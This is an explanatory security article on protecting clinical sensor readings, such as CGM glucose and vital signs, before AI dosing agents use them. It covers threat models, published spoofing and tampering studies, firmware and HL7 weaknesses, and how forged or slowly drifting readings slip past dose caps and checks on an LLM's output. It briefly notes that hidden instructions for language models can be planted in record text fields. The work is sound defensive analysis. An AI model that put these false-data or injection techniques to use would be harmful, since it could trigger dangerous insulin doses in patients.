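# Authenticating clinical sensor measurements before AI agents act on them

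## How a measurement travels from the patient to an AI agent

Authenticating a clinical sensor measurement means establishing where it came from, and whether anything changed it on the way, before a clinician or software acts on it. This draws on cryptography, medical device engineering and physiology. Hospitals have collected measurements electronically for decades, mostly for nurses and doctors to look at. AI agents now use the same measurements. These agents are software built on AI models that reads patient data and proposes or carries out actions such as dose changes. A nurse who sees a strange glucose value can check the patient, or check whether the sensor has come partly off the arm. An agent has only the data it receives, so it can base a dose on a forged or misfiled number.

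A reading here is one reported measurement, consisting of a value with its unit, time, device and patient. The number 90 is no use for dosing insulin unless it is known to mean 90 mg/dL of glucose, measured at 14:05 by sensor 7F3 on the patient in bed 12. Different equipment supplies these parts, and each part can be wrong even when the others are right.

### The path of one reading

Suppose the patient in bed 12 wears a continuous glucose monitor (CGM), a sensor that reports the glucose level every one to five minutes. The figures that follow are invented, but the stages are typical.

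The path begins at the transducer, the part of the sensor that turns a physical quantity into an electrical signal. In most CGMs, it is a thin filament under the skin. An enzyme on the filament reacts with glucose in the fluid between the cells, producing a tiny current that rises with the glucose concentration. When blood glucose is changing fast, the glucose level in this fluid lags behind it by several minutes, so the signal is already slightly out of date.

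Firmware, the software built into the device, turns the current into a number. In its simplest form the calculation is

G = (I − I₀) / S

where I is the measured current, I₀ the background current that flows when no glucose is present, and S the sensitivity of the sensor. With a background of 2 nanoamperes and a sensitivity of 0.2 nanoamperes per mg/dL, a current of 20 nanoamperes gives (20 − 2) / 0.2 = 90 mg/dL. Real firmware also smooths the signal and corrects for the ageing of the sensor. It then adds the unit, a time or a running count, and the sensor's identifier.

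The sensor sends the result by radio, usually Bluetooth Low Energy, to a phone or a bedside receiver. The radio link should not change the value, but it can delay it. When a patient leaves the ward for a scan, many sensors store their readings and send them in a batch once the connection returns, so a reading taken at 14:05 may arrive at 15:00. Encryption on the radio link ends at the receiver, which then holds the reading unencrypted.

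The reading then goes to the gateway, a system that collects readings from devices and passes them on. The gateway often changes the data more than any other stage does. It rewrites the manufacturer's format into one that hospital systems accept, may convert the unit (for glucose, 90 mg/dL is 5.0 mmol/L), may discard some readings to save space, and may timestamp the rest using its own clock. The patient's name is often added at this stage too. The sensor transmits a serial number but nothing about who is wearing it, so the gateway or a neighbouring system looks up which patient the staff assigned to that sensor. If the assignment is out of date, a good measurement is recorded in the wrong patient's chart.

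The electronic record then stores the reading. Under FHIR, the HL7 standard for exchanging health data, the reading becomes an Observation resource with separate fields for the value, the patient, the device, the time of measurement and the time of release. The base standard requires a status and a code for the thing measured, but the device and the time of measurement are optional. If the gateway files the CGM value under a code for blood glucose, later software cannot distinguish it from a laboratory result.

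Finally, a program fetches the entry for the agent, perhaps through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an interface AI agents use to read data and call tools. If the agent uses a language model, the program turns the entry into text. A line such as "latest glucose: 90" no longer includes the unit, time or device, and "latest" may mean the value measured most recently or the one received most recently.

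### Four questions about the same number

Someone who asks whether the 90 mg/dL is genuine may mean any of four things.

A reading has integrity if nobody and nothing has altered it since it was produced. A value that left the sensor as 90 and reached the agent as 190 lacks integrity. Integrity alone is a weak guarantee, because a reading that an attacker invented and nobody altered afterwards also has it.

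A separate question is whether the reading is authentic, meaning that it comes from the device listed as its source. If a program on the hospital network posts values under the name of sensor 7F3, those values are not authentic, however plausible they are.

Freshness refers to how old a reading is when the agent uses it. Suppose the agent reads the 14:05 value at 14:50. If glucose has fallen by 1 mg/dL a minute since then, it has dropped from 90 to 45 mg/dL, which is dangerously low. The reading is still unaltered and authentic, but it is useless because it is out of date. An attacker can exploit this by recording a real reading and sending it again later.

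The remaining question is whether the value is true of this patient. It may not be, even if no one has tampered with any component. Suppose the sensor's sensitivity drifts down by a tenth, from 0.2 to 0.18 nanoamperes per mg/dL, while the firmware still divides the current by 0.2. A true glucose of 100 mg/dL now produces 18 nanoamperes, and the device reports 90 mg/dL. The value is also wrong for this patient if the sensor is on someone else, even when the reading is accurate for that person. A plausibility check, which tests whether a value fits the patient's physiology, recent history and other sensors, can catch some of these errors.

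### What the cryptographic tools establish

Cryptography works on bytes and keys. It can show that a message is unchanged and which key was used to authenticate it. With additional mechanisms, it can also show that the message is recent.

A digital signature is a code, made with a private key, that anyone with the matching public key can check. Sensor 7F3 would keep a private key *sk* inside its hardware and release the public key *pk*. For a message *m* containing the value, unit, time and device identifier, the firmware computes σ = Sign(*sk*, *m*) and sends σ with *m*. The receiver runs Verify(*pk*, *m*, σ). The check succeeds only if the holder of *sk* signed exactly that message, so it fails if a gateway changes 90 to 190, or even converts the reading to the equivalent 5.0 mmol/L. The signature protects only the contents of *m*, so if the designer left the time out of *m*, anyone could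 change the time without causing the check to fail.

A message authentication code (MAC) does a similar job with one secret key, which the sender and receiver share. The sensor computes a tag from the key and the message, and the receiver repeats the computation and compares the results. MACs need less computation than signatures and are shorter, typically 16 or 32 bytes against 64 for a common elliptic-curve signature, which matters in a device that runs for days on a tiny battery. But anyone who can check a tag can also forge one. A gateway that holds the key could write 190 and compute a fresh tag, and an investigator could not tell whether the sensor or the gateway had produced it.

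To rely on a signature, a receiver must also know whose public key verified it. A certificate is a signed statement that a public key belongs to a named device or organisation. The manufacturer or the hospital might issue one for sensor 7F3, and a receiver that trusts the issuer can then accept that the key belongs to that sensor. Certificates expire, and issuers can revoke them if the private key leaks.

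TLS, the protocol that encrypts ordinary web traffic, normally requires only the server to present a certificate. In mutual TLS both ends present one, so a gateway and a record server can each confirm the other's identity before any data moves. Mutual TLS protects only that connection, which often starts well after the data leaves the sensor. The record server can therefore confirm that the gateway sent a reading, but not that the gateway received it from a sensor.

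| Tool | Unaltered? | From the named device? | Current? | True of this patient? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digital signature | Yes, for the signed fields | Yes, if the private key is still secret and the public key is known to be the device's | Only if the signed fields include a time or counter that the receiver checks | No |
| MAC | Yes, against anyone without the key | Only that some holder of the key made it | Same condition as for a signature | No |
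| Certificate | No | Links a key to a device name; needs a signature or connection made with that key | No; its expiry date concerns the key | No |
| Mutual TLS | Yes, between the two ends of the connection | Only if the device itself is one end | Blocks replay of captured traffic, but not an old reading sent as new | No |

A signature over a reading taken at 14:05 today will still verify next month, so the receiver has to either compare the signed time with its own clock or reject any reading whose count does not exceed the previous one. The time comparison is unreliable if the sensor's clock is wrong.

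### Systems that dose from readings in 2026

Several products already act on such readings, but they differ in how much of the path they use. In the United States, most of them reach the market through 510(k) clearance, in which the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) finds a device "substantially equivalent" to one already on sale. A device can be cleared this way without a trial in patients.

UpDoc is the clearest case of an AI agent among them. FDA (2025) cleared it on 23 December 2025 to give insulin instructions to adults with type 2 diabetes, and FDA's *510(k) Premarket Notification* entry confirms the date and lists it as a drug dose calculator. Patients can type or speak their glucose values or enter them in a chat, and a Bluetooth glucose meter or CGM can also supply them. A clinician sets the insulin type, the starting and maximum doses, the glucose target and the adjustment rules,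 from which the software computes each new dose. Changes are limited to 20% in either direction unless the clinician chooses otherwise. If a symptom is not covered by the protocol, the system locks and tells the patient to seek medical help. FDA's summary does not describe a clinician approving each dose, though repeated decreases trigger a clinician's review. The company did no clinical testing for the clearance.

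FDA's documents mention a "Conversation Service (UpDoc Agent)" but not a language model. The claim that the product uses one comes from UpDoc (2026), which announced on 25 June the clearance of the first medical software to use patient-facing large language models. *UpDoc Debuts First FDA-Cleared Patient-Facing Clinical LLM for Insulin Management* (2026), from the trade outlet HLTH, tied the announcement to the December clearance. *First FDA-Cleared AI Agent and LLM Enabled Device Confirmed* (2026), an analysis by the consultancy Innolitics, had left open whether a newer clearance existed. On Innolitics' reading, the language model gathers facts and a conventional program calculates the dose. The main danger would then be that the model records a wrong fact, such as 19 when the patient says "ninety".

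The clearance also covers a list of changes that UpDoc may make later without a new submission, including adding new sources of glucose data such as Apple HealthKit. For these changes, FDA's *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary* requires the dosing logic to stay deterministic, so that the same inputs always give the same dose, and imported data to match manually entered values exactly, with no unit conversion errors. An exact match shows that the value was copied correctly, but it does not establish that a sensor produced the value or that the value is recent. If the patient typed the value, there may be no device to authenticate.

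MODI, an app from the Israeli company DreaMed Diabetes, involves clinicians less than UpDoc does. DreaMed Diabetes (2026) announced on 28 September that FDA had cleared MODI to turn CGM and insulin data into dose recommendations for adults with type 2 diabetes who inject insulin. The recommendations go straight to the patient, and no clinician has to configure the initial insulin settings or approve individual changes, although The Jerusalem Post's *Israeli startup develops injection-based diabetes app, receives FDA clearance* describes MODI as a prescription product. DreaMed's release gives no 510(k) number, so the evidence for the clearance is the company's own statement, whereas UpDoc's clearance is in FDA's records. The release mentions no language model, and a trial listing, ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *Safety Evaluation of MODI, an Insulin Titration Algorithm, in Adults With Diabetes*, points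 to a conventional algorithm. Because CGM data is MODI's main input and no clinician stands between the calculation and the patient, MODI depends more heavily than UpDoc on the sensor end of the measurement's path.

Insulin pump controllers use CGM readings to adjust insulin delivery without anyone approving each change. FDA cleared one of them, Tandem's Control-IQ+, on 24 April 2026 under the class "Interoperable Automated Glycemic Controller", according to its *510(k) Premarket Notification* entry.

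Hospital software for intravenous insulin is more conservative. FDA (2026) cleared EndoTool IV Cloud 1.0 on 1 May, and *Glooko Launches EndoTool IV Cloud* (Pennic, 2026) reported its commercial launch in November. The program recommends insulin and carbohydrate doses from the patient's current and earlier glucose values. Its dosing algorithm is unchanged from the previous version. Innolitics' *EndoTool IV (3.1)* describes the algorithm as mathematical modelling, and FDA's summary mentions no language model. A healthcare professional must make the final dose decision. The user also supplies the glucose values, so if a nurse reads 90 off a screen and types it in, any signature on the sensor's message doesn't reach the program.

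The most ambitious plans are for heart failure. The Advanced Research Projects Agency for Health (ARPA-H), a US government research funder, runs a $62.7 million programme called ADVOCATE to develop agents that adjust medications autonomously, according to its *ADVOCATE* page. The agents' inputs would come largely from patients' homes. *ARPA-H Awards UpDoc Up to $9.2M to Lead ADVOCATE Autonomous Clinical AI* (Pennic, 2026) lists connected scales, blood pressure cuffs and health records, and Tempus, one of the three companies building agents, also lists home heart-rate monitors. The FDA has not authorised any of these agents, and the companies must apply for authorisation within 24 months of the contract award.

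Two of the three designs prevent the language model from making the final decision. Atman Health (2026) uses a language model to interpret records and talk to patients, while a deterministic engine with more than 9,000 explicit clinical criteria chooses the treatment. According to ARPA-H, UpDoc's agent for the programme will check every proposed action against clinician-built rules before carrying it out. ARPA-H's description of the Tempus agent does not specify which component will decide on doses. Stanford University is building a separate AI supervisor to detect unsafe recommendations once the agents are in use. As ARPA-H describes them, these safeguards check an agent's proposed actions, so a rule that permits a higher dose at a given blood pressure will still permit it when the blood pressure reading is false.

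## Who could alter a reading, and at which point

A reading can become false at any stage between the patient and the agent, but different people can reach different stages. A visitor can touch the sensor at bed 12 but not the hospital's gateway, which an engineer at the hosting company can reach without ever entering the ward. A threat model sets out who could interfere with a system, where, and with what result. Without one, a designer may protect one stage and overlook the next.

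### Building the threat model

*Playbook for Threat Modeling Medical Devices* (2021) is a detailed public guide from MITRE, a US non-profit research organisation, and the Medical Device Innovation Consortium. The FDA paid for it, but it is not official FDA guidance. It follows four questions from the security engineer Adam Shostack: what the team is working on, what can go wrong, what the team will do about it, and whether it did a good job. *Cybersecurity Risk Analysis for Medical Devices in the Era of Evolving Technologies* (Chase, Coley and colleagues, 2026) points manufacturers to the same questions for devices that depend on cloud services. The playbook does not prescribe one technique. For sensor readings, a team can answer the first two questions in five steps.

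The first step is to draw the data flow. The guide uses five symbols, for running code, stored data, flows, outside parties and trust boundaries. For bed 12, the drawing shows the sensor, the phone or receiver, the gateway, the record, the program that fetches readings, and the agent. Each arrow needs a label for what travels along it and how, such as "glucose value and count, Bluetooth". The drawing should also include things that carry no readings but can change them: the sensor's update channel, its service ports, the table that assigns sensors to patients, and the source of each clock. MITRE and MDIC's worked example, a fictional ankle monitor, includes the phone's app store and the doctor's computer because both interact with the product, even though the manufacturer controls neither.

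The next step is to mark each point where trust changes. A trust boundary separates parts of the system between which the designer wants to enforce some control. Logins, locks, firewalls and data from equipment that someone else runs usually indicate one. MITRE and MDIC recommend drawing each boundary as a closed shape, because a single line can hide flows. A boundary with no arrow across it also deserves attention, since the diagram may be missing a route. One of their examples is a sensor that collects data from an untrusted source. Every transducer does this to some extent. The CGM in bed 12 measures whatever fluid reaches its filament and has no way to verify whose it is.

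A reading from bed 12 crosses at least five boundaries: between skin and transducer, sensor and phone, phone and gateway, gateway and record, and record and agent. Another boundary surrounds the sensor's manufacturer, which can replace the firmware.

Who can alter a reading depends on which boundary they can reach. A visitor, staff member or patient at the bedside can move the sensor to another person or expose the transducer to a false signal. If a product accepts typed glucose values, as UpDoc does, the patient can enter a wrong one. Someone on the network, perhaps working through an infected office computer, can read and change messages that lack cryptographic protection. Insiders have valid logins, so authentication will not stop a nurse or an administrator from assigning sensor 7F3 to the wrong patient. Suppliers include the device maker, the reseller and the cloud host. Chase and colleagues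 warn that manufacturers may find it hard to run security tests on services that third parties manage. Malware on a phone or gateway can reach the readings after the radio link's encryption has ended, without anyone being nearby.

The attacker's aim affects what the false readings look like. Someone who wants to injure one patient needs a believable value that leads to a harmful dose, whereas an extortionist may want the hospital to notice. A patient might report high glucose to obtain more insulin. Someone hiding a patient's deterioration will send normal values, which will pass a check that flags only unusual ones.

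The last step is to rank the threats by harm and by the access they require. Probability would be a better guide than access, but there are no reliable figures for deliberate attacks on readings. An invented ranking for bed 12 follows.

| Rank | Threat | Access needed | Patients exposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Malware on the gateway rewrites values | Control of one hospital server, possibly from outside | Everyone whose devices report through it |
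| 2 | Someone on the ward network changes messages | A connection to that network and knowledge of the message format | Most of the ward |
| 3 | A false update replaces the sensor's firmware | Control of the supplier's update channel | Everyone wearing that model |
| 4 | Malware on a phone rewrites values | One infected phone | One, or many if the app itself is malicious |
| 5 | An insider changes the sensor's patient assignment | A valid login | One or two |
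| 6 | Someone at the bedside feeds the sensor a false signal | Time in the room | One |

The worst outcome for an individual is the same in every row, because a false 190 mg/dL leads to the same insulin dose wherever it enters. The rows differ in how many people the attack exposes and how hard it is to carry out. The order is debatable. A hospital that cannot tell whether its sensors check their updates should probably move the third threat to the top. The fifth threat ranks low as an attack, but staff can also assign a sensor to the wrong patient by mistake, which may be enough to justify a defence.

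### False signals at the transducer

Some infusion pumps count drops to check how much fluid they deliver. A small sensor clips around the drip chamber and shines infrared light across it. Each falling drop briefly dims the light, and the pump adjusts its motor based on the count. *This ain't your dose* (Park, Son and colleagues, 2016) showed that a second infrared source could defeat this system in two pumps.

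Strong light saturates the receiver, so its output reaches a ceiling and stops changing. The pump then misses real drops, measures too little flow, and speeds up. Interrupting the light has the opposite effect, because the pump counts each interruption as a drop and slows down. The researchers extracted one pump's software and found that it detected drops only from relative changes in the signal, with no test for excessive light. That pump had an alarm for abnormal drop counts, but the team found patterns of light that did not set it off.

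Over ten minutes, the attack made a pump deliver as much as 3.33 times the intended fluid or as little as 0.65 times, according to the paper's abstract. The measurements in the body are slightly more extreme; in one test, a pump delivered about 18 mL instead of 5 mL. Only one of the pumps over-delivered, and only at set rates below 76.5 mL an hour. The other pump's sensor was just as easy to blind, but its motor did not speed up, so the attack could only make it under-deliver.

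The attacker needs a line of sight to the sensor. Park and colleagues ran most of their experiments from about 10 centimetres and succeeded from as far as 12 metres, though aiming was difficult at that range. The pumps delivered fluid into a measuring cylinder, not a patient. Both were commercial products with European safety certification. Park and colleagues do not report the pumps' age or any fix by the manufacturers, but they propose defences. The pump could raise an alarm when the light exceeds its normal maximum, or switch off its emitter at random moments and check that the receiver detects no light. A physical shield around the sensor would block outside light, at extra cost.

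Nobody altered a message in this attack, so if the drop sensor had signed its output, every signature would have been valid. The infusion pump safety requirements that the paper quotes had a similar gap. They called for an alarm when the flow sensor reports too much fluid, which doesn't help when the flow sensor itself is under attack. Other transducers and their wiring have comparable weaknesses. For example, the leads of implanted heart devices can pick up electromagnetic interference.

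### Messages on the ward network

Bedside monitors usually send their data to a central station, where one person can watch many patients. Douglas McKee, a security researcher, tested whether someone on the network could change vital signs before they reached the station. McAfee's *80 to 0 in Under 5 Seconds* (2018) describes how he bought a monitor and a compatible station on eBay. Both dated from around 2004, but several local hospitals confirmed that they still used these models.

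The monitor sent its data unencrypted, and the station could not reliably verify the sender. McKee's first attempts to replay a recorded heartbeat failed because the station required an opening exchange of messages and a counter that increased with each message. Once McKee's program reproduced both, the station accepted it as the monitor. A cheap single-board computer then sent a steady 80 beats a minute while the real monitor was off the network. Because no signature or MAC covered the counter, anyone who understood the format could supply the next number.

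In a second experiment the real monitor stayed connected. McKee diverted its traffic and sent the station a heart rate of 180 instead, while the bedside screen still showed the true rhythm. Shaun Nordeck, a doctor who advised on the project, thought intermittent false rhythms could lead to unnecessary tests, longer stays and side effects from unneeded heart drugs. He also thought staff would probably overlook a brief loss of signal, since movement or a change of clothes often causes one.

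A nurse can discover this attack by looking at the bedside monitor, but an agent that receives its data from the central station has nothing to compare that data with unless the designer gives it a second route to the bedside device.

The attacker must be on the same network as the equipment and know its protocol. McAfee reported the problem to the vendor but does not mention a fix. It recommends that vendors encrypt and authenticate the traffic, and that hospitals keep medical devices on an isolated network. Isolation makes the attack harder, but any infected machine on that network would still have the access McKee had.

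### Firmware that accepts unchecked files

An attacker who controls a device's firmware can change a value before it is signed. The Contec CMS8000, a Chinese-made patient monitor that resellers also sell under other names, shows how an attacker might gain that control. *Contec CMS8000 Contains a Backdoor* (2025), a firmware analysis by the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, describes a function that connects to a fixed outside address, copies whatever files it finds there and overwrites the monitor's own. The function does not check the files' origin or integrity, and it keeps no record of what it replaced. The address belonged to a university, not to Contec or a hospital. The monitor also sent patient data to that address at start-up.

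Contec supplied two revised versions of the firmware in late 2024. The second no longer switched on the network port at start-up, but this did not disable the function, which switches the port on itself.

To use this route, an attacker must control or impersonate the outside address, and someone must start an update on the monitor. CISA's *Contec Health CMS8000 Patient Monitor (Update A)* describes a separate flaw that is easier to exploit, in which specially formed network messages could let an attacker run code on the device. It also warns that an attacker could exploit all the vulnerable monitors on a shared network at once. CISA did not demonstrate a false vital sign by either route. But an attacker who replaced the program that calculates the heart rate could presumably also change the number on the screen, and a nurse would have to examine the patient to notice. Accordingly, the FDA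 told staff to look for mismatches between the displayed values and the patient's physical state.

*Do the CONTEC CMS8000 Patient Monitors Contain a Chinese Backdoor?*, by the security company Claroty, concludes that the problem is most likely insecure design rather than a backdoor. Its main evidence, as SecurityWeek reports, is that the operator manual prints the address and tells customers to use it for their central management system. This makes a deliberate data-gathering campaign less likely, and Claroty thinks it should affect how urgently hospitals act. The motive matters less in deciding whether an agent may use the monitor's readings, because the device installs files without checking them whether or not the flaw was deliberate.

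Contec was still revising the monitor's firmware when CISA examined it, so the equipment was not obsolete. According to FDA's *Cybersecurity Vulnerabilities with Certain Patient Monitors from Contec and Epsimed* (2025), Contec released a patch in July 2025 that removes all networking from the monitor. A patched monitor can be read only at the bedside and can no longer send readings to an agent. Hospitals must also find the monitors before they can patch them, and relabelled models make that harder. Fox 7 Austin's *Texas Governor orders cybersecurity audit of Chinese medical devices* (2026) reports that in March 2026 the governor of Texas ordered state health agencies and public universities to list the network-capable medical devices in state-owned facilities.

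### Interfaces to the electronic record

Readings and laboratory results often reach the record as HL7 version 2 messages, a format that predates FHIR and dates from the late 1980s. A message is plain text in which vertical bars separate the fields, so a result and its unit are easy to find and change. Many hospitals send these messages across their internal networks without encrypting them or checking who sent them.

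An attacker on the network between a laboratory system and the record could intercept a result and change it. For example, the attacker could make normal blood results look like diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous condition that doctors treat with insulin. Giving insulin to a patient without the condition can cause a severe fall in glucose.

The weakness comes from how hospitals use the format rather than from any one product, so no single patch can remove it. A hospital can send the messages over an encrypted and authenticated connection, but it has to set this up for each interface, and the software at both ends must support it. The laboratory interface also matters because a laboratory glucose is a natural value for an agent to check a CGM reading against, and someone who can alter both could make them agree.

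The last stage, from the record to the agent, is also vulnerable. A person or program with permission to write to the record can add a false Observation through the normal interface. Text fields can contain hidden instructions for a language model alongside the data.

### Deriving scenarios from a control structure

In the pump, central station and Contec studies, researchers had particular equipment to examine. A manufacturer has to anticipate attacks on combinations of devices that do not exist yet, because a dosing app may work with several brands of meter and phone, which patients or hospitals connect after buying them. One way to do this is System-Theoretic Process Analysis for Security (STPA-Sec), which works backwards from the harm, whereas a data flow drawing starts from the components.

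STPA-Sec treats the system as a control loop. In insulin dosing, the agent is the controller, the dose is its control action, the patient's glucose is what it controls, and the sensor provides feedback. The analysis has five steps, shown here with an invented example:

1. Identify the losses to avoid, such as death from low glucose.
2. Identify the hazards that could lead to them, such as extra insulin when glucose is already low.
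3. List the control actions: raise the dose, lower it, hold it.
4. Work out when each action is unsafe. Raising the dose is unsafe if the true glucose is 60 mg/dL and the agent has received 190. The analyst then traces the feedback path back from the agent, asking at each component how 190 could have entered.
5. Set constraints that prevent this, for example that the agent may not raise a dose on an unauthenticated reading.

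Finding where someone could alter a reading depends on an accurate map of the system. Mitra, Hallajiyan and colleagues (2025) mapped d-Nav, an app that recommends insulin doses, in *Systems-Theoretic and Data-Driven Security Analysis in ML-enabled Medical Devices*. Its dosing model can run on the phone or in the cloud, and that choice changes which links cross the internet. They identified possible entry points in a compatible glucose meter, the Wi-Fi connections, the link from the meter's cloud server to the dosing model, and the phone's Android system. An attacker could use any of these to feed the dosing model false data without altering the model itself.

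SAMD (Hallajiyan, Ge and colleagues, 2026), a tool from the same research group, automates part of the fourth step. It treats every component in the control structure as a possible place to inject false data. The analyst supplies the control structure, a description of the system, and the type of machine learning involved with its known weaknesses. SAMD first extracts the technologies in use, such as Bluetooth or a particular operating system, from the product's documents, and discards any term that does not appear in them word for word. For each technology, it retrieves up to ten of the most recent entries from CVE, a public catalogue of known vulnerabilities. A language model then filters out those an attacker could not plausibly use to alter the data. Finally, a language model writes a scenario for each remaining vulnerability, from reconnaissance to the effect on the patient.

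The researchers tested SAMD on five FDA-cleared products: d-Nav and four others that analyse CT scans, retinal images, embryos and video of resting patients. SAMD found all 30 technologies in the public documents. Those documents contained no information on firmware or electromagnetic susceptibility for any of the five products, so the test included no scenarios involving either. A manufacturer could get better results by using its internal documents.

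SAMD retrieved 165 vulnerabilities and selected 57 as relevant. Hallajiyan and colleagues checked the 57 by hand and agreed with 36 (63.2%). For d-Nav, they agreed with only four of nine. They also checked 22 of the 108 vulnerabilities SAMD had rejected and found no mistakes. This is encouraging but not conclusive, because if SAMD had wrongly rejected 12, a random sample of 22 would miss all of them about one time in twenty.

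The paper's 95.3% accuracy for the scenarios is an average that weights each product equally. Four products scored 100%, and the retinal product, which accounted for 17 of the 36 scenarios, scored 76.5%. Counted by scenario, accuracy is 32 of 36, or 89%. Two other language models judged the scenarios, and both had to accept every step for a scenario to count as accurate. They assessed whether the steps fitted the system and the vulnerability, which is a weaker test than carrying out the attack. People checked only one scenario per product, when choosing which language model to use.

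SAMD can also miss older vulnerabilities. It looks only at recent catalogue entries, so 35 of the 36 vulnerabilities it confirmed dated from 2025. Attacks on equipment like McKee's 2004 central station may depend on flaws too old to be among the ten newest entries. Other attacks, such as an insider using a valid login, have no catalogue entry. SAMD is useful for producing candidates quickly, taking about three minutes for the retinal product against an estimated five and a half hours by hand. It cannot establish that the list is complete, and its developers recommend a final human review.

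### Evidence of attacks on real patients

None of the cases above includes a documented attack on a real patient. The pump and central station demonstrations took place on test equipment. For the Contec monitors and their relabelled versions, FDA knew of no related incidents, injuries or deaths, and CISA had received no reports of public exploitation. Mitra and colleagues judged 11 of 15 medical devices with machine learning to be open to false data injection, based on known vulnerabilities rather than attacks on patients.

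The lack of known cases is weak evidence that attacks do not happen. The Contec function left no record of the files it replaced, and a believable false reading looks much like an ordinary sensor error, which is common. Mitra and colleagues cite a study of adverse event reports for medical devices that use machine learning, in which more than 80% involved missing or wrong data at the point of collection. Such a report would not necessarily show whether someone had caused the error deliberately.

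Cyberattacks with other aims have disrupted treatment. Chase and colleagues note that a ransomware attack on the cloud services of Elekta, a supplier of cancer treatment equipment, affected care at more than 170 facilities. The attack withheld data rather than falsifying it, but it shows how many hospitals an attacker can reach through one supplier. A designer can reasonably assume that falsifying readings is technically possible and that its frequency is unknown. The case for the cheaper defences does not depend on that frequency, because many of them also catch accidental errors.

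### Defences at each point

| Attack point | Who can reach it | Defences that address it | What they leave open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transducer | Someone at the bedside or within range | Shielding; limits on signal strength; random emitter switch-off; comparison with a second sensor | Believable false signals that affect both sensors; signatures do not help here |
| Device firmware | Supplier; someone on the network if the device has flaws | Signed updates that the device checks; a record of installed versions; blocked outside connections | A supplier that signs harmful firmware |
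| Radio link and ward network | Someone nearby or on the network | A signature or MAC covering the value, time and counter; encryption; network isolation | Stolen keys; blocked or delayed messages |
| Phone or gateway | Malware; insider; cloud host | A signature from the sensor that later systems can still check; restricted software on the gateway | Unit conversion and other legitimate changes, which break the signature |
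| Patient assignment | Insider; staff by mistake | A scan of patient and sensor together; logged changes; comparison with the patient's history | A sensor that someone moves after the scan |
| Record interface | Someone on the network; insider | Mutual TLS; limited write permissions; the original signature stored with the reading | False data from a system with valid credentials |
| Program that feeds the agent | Insider; supplier; anyone who can write to the record | A verification gate, meaning non-AI software that checks each reading before the agent uses it | Authentic readings that are wrong but plausible |

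## What a false reading does to a dosing decision

A forged reading can cause harm through a dosing calculation that works exactly as intended. The simplest such calculation gives the correction dose, which is the insulin a person takes to bring high glucose down to a target:

dose = (glucose − target) / correction factor

The correction factor is how much one unit of insulin lowers that person's glucose. A clinician usually sets both the factor and the target.

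Suppose the patient in bed 12 has a target of 110 mg/dL and a correction factor of 40 mg/dL per unit. The true reading of 90 gives (90 − 110) / 40 = −0.5, which is negative, so the patient needs no insulin. If an attacker changes the reading to 270, the calculation gives (270 − 110) / 40 = 4 units. Four units are enough to lower glucose by about 160 mg/dL, but this patient's glucose is only 90 mg/dL.

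The real fall would be smaller, because the body resists low glucose by releasing stored glucose. That defence is often weak in people who have had type 1 diabetes for years, and a patient can lose consciousness long before glucose approaches zero. *GlucOS* (2024), a design for secure insulin delivery, treats low glucose as the most serious risk of synthetic insulin and notes that nothing can remove insulin from the body after delivery. A correct reading five minutes later can prevent the next dose, but the patient would still need sugar to counter the first.

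The correction factor has no effect on the size of the expected fall. A child with a factor of 100 would receive 1.6 units instead of 4, and those 1.6 units would also lower glucose by 160 mg/dL. If the false reading is above the target, the dose pushes the true glucose towards

true − (false − target) = target − (false − true)

so the patient ends up below the target by the size of the error. An error of 40 mg/dL leads to 70, the usual threshold for low glucose, and an error of 60 leads to 50.

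### Caps, rate limits and insulin already given

Dosing software normally adds limits to the formula, the simplest being a cap on each dose. With a cap of 2 units, the dose given for the forged 270 would lower the patient's glucose by 80 mg/dL, from 90 to 10, which could still be fatal. A cap of 1 unit would leave the patient at 50. But a patient whose glucose really is 270 needs the full 4 units, so a cap low enough to make the forgery harmless would also undertreat genuine high glucose.

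Some software limits the change in dose instead. UpDoc's default limit of 20% per change would allow a daily dose of 20 units to rise to 24. If the false readings continued, two more 20% increases would bring it to about 34.6 units, unless the clinician's maximum dose stopped it earlier.

Most calculators also subtract active insulin, meaning insulin from earlier doses that is still working:

dose = (glucose − target) / correction factor − active insulin

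Five minutes after the 4-unit dose, the sensor still reports 270. The formula again yields 4 units, but about 4 are still active, so the software subtracts them and gives nothing. Without the subtraction, it could give 4 units every five minutes. Two hours later, if half the insulin has worn off and the forged value has not changed, the software gives another 2 units. Subtracting active insulin therefore limits how much is active at once, but a forged reading that persists can still cause further doses.

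A limit on how fast readings may change would catch the original forgery. Its rise from 90 to 270 mg/dL in five minutes is 36 mg/dL a minute, far faster than glucose normally changes, so the software could reject the reading instead of dosing from it.

A safety limit can fail during an attack if it relies on the forged reading. *Interpretable Language Model for Closed-Loop Type 1 Diabetes Control* (Sarkar, 2026) describes a controller in which a language model proposes each dose and conventional software checks it before the pump acts. The software estimates active insulin and reduces any dose that would take the total above a limit set for the patient. It also blocks everything except background insulin when glucose is near the low range and falling quickly, for example below 100 mg/dL and dropping by more than 2 mg/dL a minute. A forged glucose value does not change the record of delivered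 insulin, so the limit on active insulin still works. But the low-glucose block relies on the CGM, so it won't trigger for a patient who is at 90 mg/dL and falling while the sensor reports a steady 270.

Sarkar's design also compares the model's dose with its written explanation. If the model recommended a large dose while writing that glucose was falling rapidly, the software would discard the recommendation. This check can catch contradictions, but it can miss a forged reading of 270, because the model can recommend 4 units and explain that glucose is high without contradicting itself.

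### A small error that persists

An attacker who wants to avoid these limits can raise the readings slowly. Suppose the attacker adds a false amount that grows by 1 mg/dL a minute for an hour and then stays at 60. The patient's true glucose is 90, so the software then receives 150 and gives (150 − 110) / 40 = 1 unit. The figures below compare this with the sudden forgery, using invented limits.

| Reading the software receives | Limit in force | New insulin | Where true glucose is heading |
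|---|---|---|---|
| 90, true | None | 0 units | 90 mg/dL |
| 270, all at once | None | 4 units | Below zero on paper |
| 270, all at once | 2-unit cap | 2 units | 10 mg/dL |
| 270, all at once | Rejects changes above 5 mg/dL a minute | 0 units | 90 mg/dL |
| 150, reached over an hour | Both of the above | 1 unit | 50 mg/dL |

The gradual forgery stays within both limits. The dose is half the cap, and the false component grows by only 5 mg/dL with each five-minute reading. As the insulin works, the reported glucose falls from 150 to 110 and the correction appears successful, although the true value is now 50. A controller that keeps adjusting insulin will tend to hold the patient at that level, because it steers the reported value to the target.

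The error also shifts every alarm that uses the same sensor. An alarm set for 70 mg/dL would not sound until the true glucose reached 10. An attacker needs sustained access for this, whereas one forged value may be enough for a sudden attack. Meals, exercise and sensor noise would make the result less regular than the table shows.

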